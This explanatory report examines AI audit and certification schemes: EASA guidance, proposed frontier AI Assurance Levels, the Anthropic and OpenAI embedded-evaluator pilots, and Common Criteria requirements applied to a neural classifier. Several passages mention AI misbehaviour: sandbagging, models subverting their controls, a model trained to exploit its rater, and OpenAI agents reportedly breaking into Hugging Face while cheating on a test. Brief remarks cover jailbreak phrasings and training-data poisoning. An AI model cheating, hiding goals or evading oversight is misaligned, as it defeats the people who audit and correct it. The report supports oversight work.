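EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. Companies can already use the guidance to agree special conditions with the agency for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that Guillaume Soudain, the head of the agency's AI programme, said a traffic detection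 system might be certified early in 2026.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the proposed material to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace, the notice sets out a general framework, which a second notice will apply to particular areas of aviation. Consultation on the first notice closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to issue its responses or the second notice.

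In June 2026 EASA also began consulting on a new edition of its guidance. Ryan reports that the new edition adds AI level 3 and two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty for auditors, because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect.

A shared technical standard is also late. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed the standard as under development. EASA had worried that it wouldn't be ready in time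 to support the new European rules.

The standard uses much the same steps as EASA's guidance and leaves DO-178C in place for the ordinary software around the model. Its first edition will apply only to levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. The committee's published schedule lists the standard's supporting material and a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

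## Proposed assurance levels for frontier AI companies

EASA limits the harm a neural network can do by restricting what it may be used for on an aircraft. That is harder with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers decide how to use their general-purpose models, and whose staff also use unreleased ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore proposed auditing the companies themselves, at one of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The proposal covers *frontier* developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits.

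### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*: treating a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four types. Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and its engineers also use an unreleased coding agent, a program that can change files and run commands by itself.

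- *Portfolio blindness.* The auditors examine the chatbot and find it well controlled. Nobody examines the coding agent, which has far wider permissions.
- *Configuration drift.* The model stays the same, but a month after the audit the company lets the chatbot search the web or loosens a filter on its replies.
- *Non-compositional safety.* The model refuses to write a complete attack program, but a user gets it in harmless-looking pieces from separate chats. The error can also run the other way, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.
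- *Boundary mismatch.* The company protects its public service well and keeps the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters.

Older schemes had the same trouble, as with the certified chip that Taiwan's identity cards used wrongly.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and surrounding systems, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. Hardware matters because computing that the company can't account for may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

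An audit of a whole company may avoid abstraction errors and still rest on unreliable measurements. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the co-authors, as saying that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. She thinks people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

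### From a few weeks to permanent inspection

| Level | Duration | Main access to the AI systems | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with some non-public information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box, with samples of training records | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
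| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box for all models, with training data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Weights, data and deployed settings, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least "very difficult" today and AAL-4 infeasible. They also say their cost estimates are very uncertain. The upper estimates look low compared with the millions that Microsoft spent on the evaluation of one operating system.

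The levels are easiest to compare by asking whether the auditors would learn of a training run that the company never mentioned.

At AAL-1, auditors send prompts to several versions of one system and read the replies, along with the model's written reasoning and the scores it gave to possible next words. They can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They run their own tests for skills such as hacking, do some *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), read the documents they receive and interview key staff about who reports to whom. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditors could miss skills that only expert prompting brings out, they largely accept the company's statements without checking them, and their conclusions soon go out of date.

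At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, test the model with all its safeguards removed, and look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They compare statistical signatures to check that customers get the same model that the auditors examined. They also read records of past incidents and release decisions, and interview people in several departments to find out whether practice matches policy. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's tests and that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors see only samples of the records, and they assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them, so they could easily miss a hidden run.

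AAL-3 auditors may examine any system, process or decision, interview anyone relevant, and follow internal communications about safety as they happen. They would probably find a large undisclosed training run, because the company has to account for its computing in detail, with cryptographic evidence of what it trained. If they found none, they could report that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. Corrupted monitoring equipment or a conspiracy among several parties could still defeat the audit. Certificates lapse automatically when something important changes, and someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

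AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections, and Brundage and colleagues think a US–Chinese agreement on AI safety might need it. Several teams with no shared dependencies make unannounced visits, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and chips produce cryptographic proof of what they are running. Inspectors also destroy some chips to look for tampering. The inspectors should find even fairly small hidden runs, and could confirm that a company had kept to limits on training a model for dangerous skills. The remaining gaps are evasion techniques nobody has thought of and undiscovered weaknesses in well-studied cryptography.

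### Access and distrust on one scale

At higher AALs, auditors can see more, and their conclusions could withstand more dishonesty by the company. The EALs have no close counterpart to this second measure. Attack potential in the Common Criteria describes outsiders who want to break the product, whereas AAL-4 auditors have to consider that the company may be using its own engineers to mislead them.

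Access and resistance to deception often go together, since it is harder to hide things from people who can look anywhere, but either can exist without the other. A company might give a laboratory all the weights of its public model but not disclose a second model in another data centre. The laboratory would then have white-box access but no protection against this deception. Inspectors who metered every chip could rule out a large secret training run without learning how any model works.

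Different readers of an audit need different things. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant mostly needs to know that competent people studied it closely. A rival government needs to know that the other side isn't cheating, and may have no interest in the model's reasoning. A single rating is a poor fit for both, so it would be clearer to give two, one for access and one for resistance to deception.

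### No demands on how the model is built

Unlike an EAL, which applies to one product, an AAL covers a whole company. Above AAL-1, the auditors keep checking after their first report. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of these checks on how fast things change, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of management, a new review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour.

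The EALs have stricter requirements for structure than the AALs, because from EAL5 an evaluator can fail a product that is too tangled to follow. No AAL restricts how a company builds its model. AAL-3 auditors are supposed to carry out "comprehensive interpretability research", but the level's description doesn't specify a result that the research must reach. Auditors could study a model for years, fail to explain most of it and still issue a favourable report at AAL-3 if the rest of the evidence was good.

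The AALs are also much less detailed than the EALs. Each AAL comes with a list of typical access and methods, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet an accepted, sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. Two laboratories could therefore do quite different work and both call it AAL-2.

They suggest choosing a level by weighing the harm that a mistaken audit could cause and the company's temptation to cut corners. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. For example, the most advanced might be companies that, within the past year, released or built a system less than three months behind the best. This definition uses capability as a stand-in for danger, which makes it easier to apply than a forecast of harm. It gives no guidance on when AAL-3 becomes necessary.

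### Why auditors want more access and companies resist

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which another of the co-authors, Stephen Casper, wrote with a different group, argues that auditors need access to a model's internals. Auditors who see only a model's replies can test only the prompts they think of. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it still has abilities that its safety training suppressed. The paper also calls for "outside the box" access to things like training data, code and the company's internal test results, which help an auditor decide what to look for.

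The argument about what black-box tests miss is convincing, but access alone doesn't ensure that evaluators will find a flaw. Infineon's evaluators had the source code and still passed the company's flawed routines.

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to hesitate to give auditors access. Giving auditors a copy of the weights creates another copy that could be stolen. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, export controls may exclude foreign nationals, and a firm that audits several rivals could carry ideas between them. One remedy is for auditors to work at the company's offices or on computers that it monitors. Another is a secure test environment that prevents auditors from taking secrets out and the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this on special hardware,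 but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it in their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

These worries shaped the talks that followed a series of incidents in 2026. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said the basic difficulty was that the information a company considers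 its most valuable property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees, though the details were unsettled. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in letting companies choose and pay their auditors.

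METR, a non-profit, got the deepest access in October. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
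3. They have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in tier 2. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, which is in tier 1, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the missing text.

The tiers grade access and freedom to publish, but don't specify what an evaluator must understand before reaching a verdict. METR also can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and other parts), which is the closest thing a neural network has to a design description. Not seeing the architecture may matter less than it sounds, because a network learns most of its behaviour during training and the architecture reveals little of that. But METR's staff couldn't check whether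 some feature of the architecture made the model harder to monitor.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on need, the materials they may receive include source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), according to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

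The assignments vary. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, so its job is closer to helping the developer than to evaluating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's job to contract work.

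Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most fully described assignment. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that they will assess:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls;
- strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion;
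- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- if a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These claims have the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They also depend on one another. A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt, so if the last claim failed, the one before it would be weaker. OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to the safety cases it is developing for frontier training. A safety case identifies the claims an assessor should test, but how thoroughly to test them is a separate decision. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors verify most or all of a company's safety case and that AAL-3 auditors verify every part that matters.

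Critics said OpenAI had delivered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

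OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

The pilots don't fit neatly on the AAL scale. Apollo's team has the training evidence and months of work that AAL-2 calls for, but only for its four questions. Transluce has more access than AAL-1 calls for, but an AAL-1 timetable. None of the evaluators has the authority to examine anything it likes, as it would at AAL-3, and all depend to some extent on the company's honesty about what else exists.

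### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

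The external auditor is to assess whether the controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and left standards to future meetings among themselves. The accord doesn't specify how much an auditor must see or understand, so a company could reasonably claim to comply after a few weeks of black-box testing, or after letting in a team like METR's for a year.

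Two California bills mainly addressed who may audit AI. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. These rules might keep out unqualified auditors, but a qualified auditor could still do shallow work.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on access and, unlike the American arrangements, doesn't rely on companies volunteering. The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and may request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code. But the Act doesn't define how well the experts must understand a model, and they could learn little from the source code about what the model will do, because that depends mostly on the weights.

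## A neural network held to the Common Criteria design requirements

The Common Criteria specify what an evaluator must understand about a product's design, in separate families of requirements. The levels proposed for AI companies don't specify what an auditor must understand about a model. If a laboratory applied the Common Criteria requirements to a neural network, the developer could easily supply some of the evidence, but nobody could supply the rest.

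Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to stop people from using it to make weapons. A small network, the *classifier*, reads each request before the chatbot does and scores it from 0 to 1. Ordinary software around the classifier splits the text into *tokens* (words and pieces of words), runs the network, blocks any request that scores 0.8 or more, and keeps a log. The classifier has 100 million weights, which the company set by training it on requests that people had labelled harmful or harmless.

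### An interface that the company can only partly specify

At EAL1, the functional specification gives the purpose, method of use and parameters of each interface. These are easy to give for the classifier, which scores requests, takes up to 512 tokens and returns one number.

From EAL2 the developer must also describe each parameter meaningfully. CCMB gives the example of a parameter i, for which "an integer" isn't an acceptable description but "an integer that indicates the number of users currently logged in" is. "A number between 0 and 1" would therefore fail as a description of the score. "The probability that the request seeks help with a weapon" sounds better, but whether it is true depends on how well the training worked, and the evaluator would have to check that.

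At EAL4 the specification covers every action of every interface. For the classifier, the company would have to state which requests score 0.8 or more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^2,406 requests of the maximum length, and the company knows no exact rule for which of them reach that score. The network only roughly follows a rule such as "requests for help with weapons". The weights define the scores exactly, but a specification that repeats the implementation gives the evaluator nothing to compare the implementation with.

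EAL5 also requires a description of all error messages that don't result from using an interface. The software around the network can report that it has run out of memory, but the network has no message for its most important failure. If a request arrives in a language missing from the training data, the network returns a score that looks like any other.

The specification also has to trace to a security requirement, and Patel thinks it is unclear what to require of a classifier. Requirements in a protection profile are typically lists, such as the permitted encryption methods, and an evaluator can test the entries one by one, but a classifier's behaviour isn't a list. The company could instead claim that the classifier blocks, for example, 99 per cent of the harmful requests in a set that the laboratory keeps secret. An evaluator can check that claim, but attackers don't pick their requests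 at random from the laboratory's set. A classifier could meet that requirement and still let through one odd phrasing every time, and attackers would soon share it.

Some people in the field attribute the difficulty to randomness. *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, says the standard rests on the principle that a given input produces a predictable, repeatable output. Because large language models don't behave that way, the abstract calls traditional evaluation of their design and tests difficult, if not impossible. Randomness is less of a problem for the classifier, which draws no random numbers when it runs. The same request gets the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. An evaluator can repeat any test, but can't predict the result of a new one without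 running the network.

### The weights as source code

The classifier does better on the implementation representation, which the standard requires to be detailed enough to generate the product "without further design decisions". The weights and the code that runs them fully meet this requirement. According to CCMB, a developer may insist that the evaluator review the implementation at a site the developer chooses, so a company worried about theft wouldn't have to hand over the weights or code.

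However, the developer must also supply the implementation in the form its staff use, and nobody at the company edits weights by hand. If the classifier blocks too many chemistry students, the engineers add harmless chemistry questions to the training data and retrain the classifier. On that reading, the training data and training program are the source code, and the weights are more like the compiled program. Under the standard, developers who use several forms should supply all of them, so an evaluator could reasonably ask for the weights, the data and the training program.

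Training would then take the place of the compiler. From EAL4 upward, the documentation for such development tools must define the meaning of every statement in the source, but nobody can define what one training example means for the finished product. A labelled question about fertiliser might change how the classifier treats gardening, explosives or both, depending on the other examples.

The standard's treatment of *shrouded* code, which developers scramble with a program to hide how it works before compiling it, is closer to the problem. CCMB warns that such code presents "significant barriers to understanding and analysis". The developer therefore has to explain the scrambling tool so that the evaluator can get the readable source code. An evaluator looking at 100 million weights faces the same barriers, but there was never a readable original to recover.

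### Layers without a stated purpose

From EAL4 up, the design description must cover individual modules. The classifier's code has obvious modules in the network's layers. There are, say, 12 of them, and each takes the numbers produced by the one before it. The company could describe layer 7 well enough for a programmer to rebuild it. The layer multiplies its input by certain matrices, applies a simple function to the results and passes the output to layer 8.

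This description gives no purpose related to the requirement. In the login server, one module updates the failure count, and the evaluator can check whether it does so correctly. As far as anybody knows, layer 7 has no job, such as "recognise requests about nerve agents", that it could do correctly or incorrectly. Its code can contain programming errors, but a mistake in what it learned doesn't contradict anything in the design.

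The evaluator also cannot save effort by sorting modules according to their role in enforcement, which CCMB describes as a first approximation of where to focus the analysis. In the classifier, every layer contributes to every score, so all of them enforce the requirement and the evaluator has no reason to look at one before another.

The last step at this level is to map the design to a sample of the implementation. The company can match the description of layer 7 to the matrices of layer 7, and the evaluator will find that the matrices have the right shape. This formally meets the requirement, but the evaluator has learned nothing about which requests the classifier will block. CCMB notes that, for a complex product, an enormous amount of detail about modules would be incomprehensible without a higher-level description.

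### Structure, and a formal policy

The Common Criteria require well-structured internals from EAL5 and simple ones from EAL6. The developer proposes the criteria for both, because products vary too much for the standard to set its own. A company could exploit this by proposing that a network is well structured if its layers are identical in form and each feeds only the next. The classifier meets that criterion, and a careless evaluator would accept it.

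Tidy layers don't make the network easier to understand. A single weight affects many unrelated judgements, so an engineer can't read only the part that handles explosives. The company also can't reorganise the weights by hand.

EAL6 requires a formal policy model, which is easier to produce than it looks for the software around the network. The policy is that the software passes a request to the chatbot only if the network scores it below 0.8. A competent team could model the software and prove that no sequence of requests, crashes or restarts lets an unscored request through. The proof assumes nothing about how the network scores requests, so it would remain valid if every request scored zero and the software blocked nothing.

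The company would really like to prove something else:

for every request x in H, s(x) ≥ 0.8

where H is the set of harmful requests. To state this theorem, somebody has to define H in mathematics. If anyone could do that in a form that a program can compute, the company could use the definition as its filter and wouldn't need a network. It trained one because people can recognise harmful requests but can't write down an exact rule for them.

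### The level each part could reach

Suppose the company submits the whole filter. The following levels are estimates from the requirements, since no laboratory has published such an exercise.

| Part | Highest level within reach | What prevents a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks and logs requests | EAL6 or EAL7, if designed for it | Cost of the formal work |
| Software that runs the network | EAL4 or EAL5 | Large libraries and graphics chips that the company didn't make and can't fully describe |
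| Network | EAL2, perhaps EAL3 | No account of what its internal parts are for |
| Whole filter | EAL2, perhaps EAL3 | The network |

At EAL2 the company can present the network as a single main part and summarise what it does. EAL3 requires a description of the behaviour, and CCMB defines that as "an explanation of everything it does", so a strict evaluator would reject a one-line account. EAL4 requires modules with purposes, a complete list of actions and a meaningful mapping to the implementation, none of which the network has.

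An AI filter might not reach even EAL2, because evaluators try publicly known weaknesses at every level, and many phrasings that have fooled such filters are posted on the Internet. An attacker needs no equipment or expertise to paste one in. If a published phrasing still works, the filter should fail even at the lowest level.

Since 2022, the Common Criteria have allowed *multi-assurance* evaluation, in which different parts of a product meet different requirements. The company could therefore seek EAL6 for the blocking software and EAL2 for the network. The certificate would be accurate, but the company would probably advertise the EAL6 rating.

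### Leaving the network outside the trusted part

One remedy, based on the reference monitor, is to keep the network outside a small trusted part. This works whenever the trusted part can apply the policy without using the network.

Suppose the company's policy forbade the chatbot from showing one customer another customer's files. The blocking software could enforce this by comparing the account number on the file with the one on the request. The policy would hold even if the chatbot misunderstood every question or an attacker took full control of it, so an evaluator could certify the comparison at a high assurance level without examining the chatbot's weights.

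Excluding the network from the target of evaluation fails for the weapons policy, because that policy depends on what a request means and only the network can judge meaning. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base. If the company excludes it, the evaluator will certify that the software acts correctly on the classifier's output without examining how the network produces that output.

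As an intermediate option, the company could limit the chatbot to a fixed list of safe topics, enforced by simple software, and use the classifier only to block further requests within that list. The certified policy would still hold when the classifier wrongly lets a request through, because the list already permits that request. But customers would lose most of what they wanted from a general-purpose chatbot. And if the company later unblocks topics because the classifier seems to be working well, safety will depend on the network again.

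Vendors have already left learned components out of evaluations. In March 2025 the Swedish company Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" firewall software, cOS Core 15, had earned EAL4+. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functions weren't part of the security target, which defines the certificate's scope, so the certification provided no evidence about them.

### Biometrics and the first AI profiles

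Phones that unlock with a face or fingerprint offer a precedent, because their matching software usually includes learned components and some have gone through Common Criteria evaluation. The profile module for biometric unlocking limits how often a phone may accept a stranger or reject its owner. Laboratories measure those rates and try to fool the sensor with photographs and artificial fingers, but the evaluation does not require anyone to explain how the matcher recognises a face.

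This is the same statistical requirement, but it suits biometrics better than the weapons filter because testers can check whether someone is the same person, whereas people disagree about which chemistry questions are harmful. A phone also locks after a few failed attempts and asks for a passcode, while someone probing the classifier can keep rewording a request or open new accounts until something works.

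Several groups are trying to extend the criteria to AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), a progress report from the working group responsible for the standard, describes most of the international projects:

- ISO/IEC 25959 will provide a table for rating the effort needed to attack image recognition based on deep learning, such as face recognition and video surveillance. It was a working draft in March. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), its editors are developing realistic attack scenarios and also looking at language models.
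- ISO/IEC 26160 will add notes on AI to the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work units, along with a new class of security functions for AI. ISO lists it as a newly registered project.
- A preliminary study is asking whether AI fits the idea of a target of evaluation at all, or whether the definition has to change.

The notes in ISO/IEC 26160 are the most likely place for official guidance on layers without purposes. Until the notes are published, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the classifier's design description.

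Protection profiles are also at an early stage. At the 2026 conference, Ilyes Azouani of the French testing company CLR Labs presented a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts it with the usual approach, in which evaluators concentrate on exploiting the model. The profile applies ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to assets specific to AI systems. It takes these assets from a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), which was open for public comment until July.

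The French agency ANSSI has also had a working group with French laboratories since 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes its methods as generic and not aimed at any particular evaluation level.

These proposals would protect the classifier's weights from theft and its training data from tampering. An attacker who can add a few thousand examples to that data can train the network to ignore a chosen phrase. But the proposals don't appear to require anyone to explain what an untampered network has learned, so developers who want to go beyond EAL3 would still have to supply the missing design evidence some other way.

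### Asking developers to show that they understand

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed evaluating whether developers understand their models, and letting them demonstrate that understanding by any method they like. He thought behavioural tests were useful for finding out what a model can do, but doubted that they could establish what it is trying to do, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. He didn't claim to have a good measure of understanding.

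The Common Criteria already assess understanding indirectly, because a developer who doesn't know how a product works will struggle to write its design description. But a company could hire people to write plausible accounts of what layer 7 does, as Orange Book vendors hired writers to satisfy their evaluators.

Predictions are harder to fake than descriptions, so a laboratory could write 1,000 requests in a style absent from the training data and ask the company to predict the classifier's decision on each without running it. A rival team that has seen only the classifier's past decisions would make its own predictions. If the company predicts no better than the rival team, whatever it knows about the internals isn't helping it predict. The laboratory would have to make sure the company didn't secretly run a copy of the network, which would predict every decision correctly.

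Anthropic has tested auditors in a related exercise, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that rated its answers. Four teams then tried to find the goal. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. Searching the training data gave the successful teams much of their help, which supports treating the data as part of the source code. However, the exercise had a known answer, while an evaluator of the classifier wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

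### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offered a more objective measure of how well somebody understands a network. It used the length of a proof, meaning the amount of computation needed to check it.

They trained very small networks to pick the largest of a few numbers. In the main case the network took four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof of the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works.

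The researchers studied the weights and found that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by checking that larger numbers receive more attention than smaller ones, that the copying step preserves the number, and that the remaining effects are too weak to change the answer. The checker handles the numbers a few at a time, so it has far fewer than 16.8 million cases to cover.

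Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. They tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network had, but the gap was smaller when the explanation behind the proof was more faithful to the network.

This is attractive to evaluators because a checker can verify the proof, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. A vague explanation of layer 7 wouldn't shorten the proof.

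The method is still far from working on the classifier. Part of each weight matrix is noise that the explanation doesn't account for. A proof has to assume the worst case for that noise, and these worst cases compound from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle. Their network had only one layer, while the classifier has 12. Their network's task, finding the largest number, also has an exact specification, so they never had to define anything like H.

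### Separate scales for the world, the goal and the proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, addresses the missing specification. It proposes that a guarantee about an AI system needs a *world model* of how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The paper gives a graded scale for each.

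At the lowest level of the scale for world models, there is no world model, and all assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. At higher levels, the world model is a trained simulator, then a model that human experts have fully audited, and near the top, a model proven to agree with the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative evidence, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof.

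On these scales, the company might have a fair verifier for the classifier (large-scale automated testing), a poor specification, and no model of what people do with the chatbot's answers.

The upper grades are very demanding for this example because a world model would have to cover how likely a given answer is to help somebody make a weapon, which depends on what that person already knows and can buy. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that people can prove strong claims about mathematical symbols but lack the detailed, accurate models needed to prove such claims about the physical world. This limitation matters less where the physics is well understood and the outputs are narrow, as when a network steers a valve in a chemical plant. There the verifier could check each proposed action against a model of the plant and reject unsafe ones. This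 is the reference monitor design again, with the network outside the trusted part.

### How much of a network researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers try to find parts of a neural network that have identifiable purposes, which its layers lack. A common technique trains a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. The second network's parts, called *features*, often respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of explosives, and could serve as the modules of a design description.

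In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a small language model with features. Their best replacement gave the same most likely next word as the original roughly half the time. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried.

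One successful analysis examined a prompt that asked the model to put together the first letters of the words in "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and say how to make the result. The model spelled out BOMB and began to give instructions before it refused. The analysis traced how it assembled the word letter by letter without detecting that the request was dangerous until it had started to answer. An evaluator could learn a lot from this case, but it explains one prompt after the fact, and a design description has to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

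Features may also leave out what matters for a classifier. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, which is the classifier's job. Detectors built from a few features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than a simple detector that used the model's raw internal numbers. The features had lost some of the information that the simple detector used, so a design description made of them would omit some of the design.

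Another approach is to build a network that people can understand, as EAL5 requires of ordinary software. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all the weights in small language models to be zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, the part of the network responsible for the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that performed equally well. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers hadn't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The classifier is small enough that a company might consider accepting the extra computation.

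### What network verification proves

Other researchers skip explanation and prove properties of the weights by calculation. The usual property is *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the answer.

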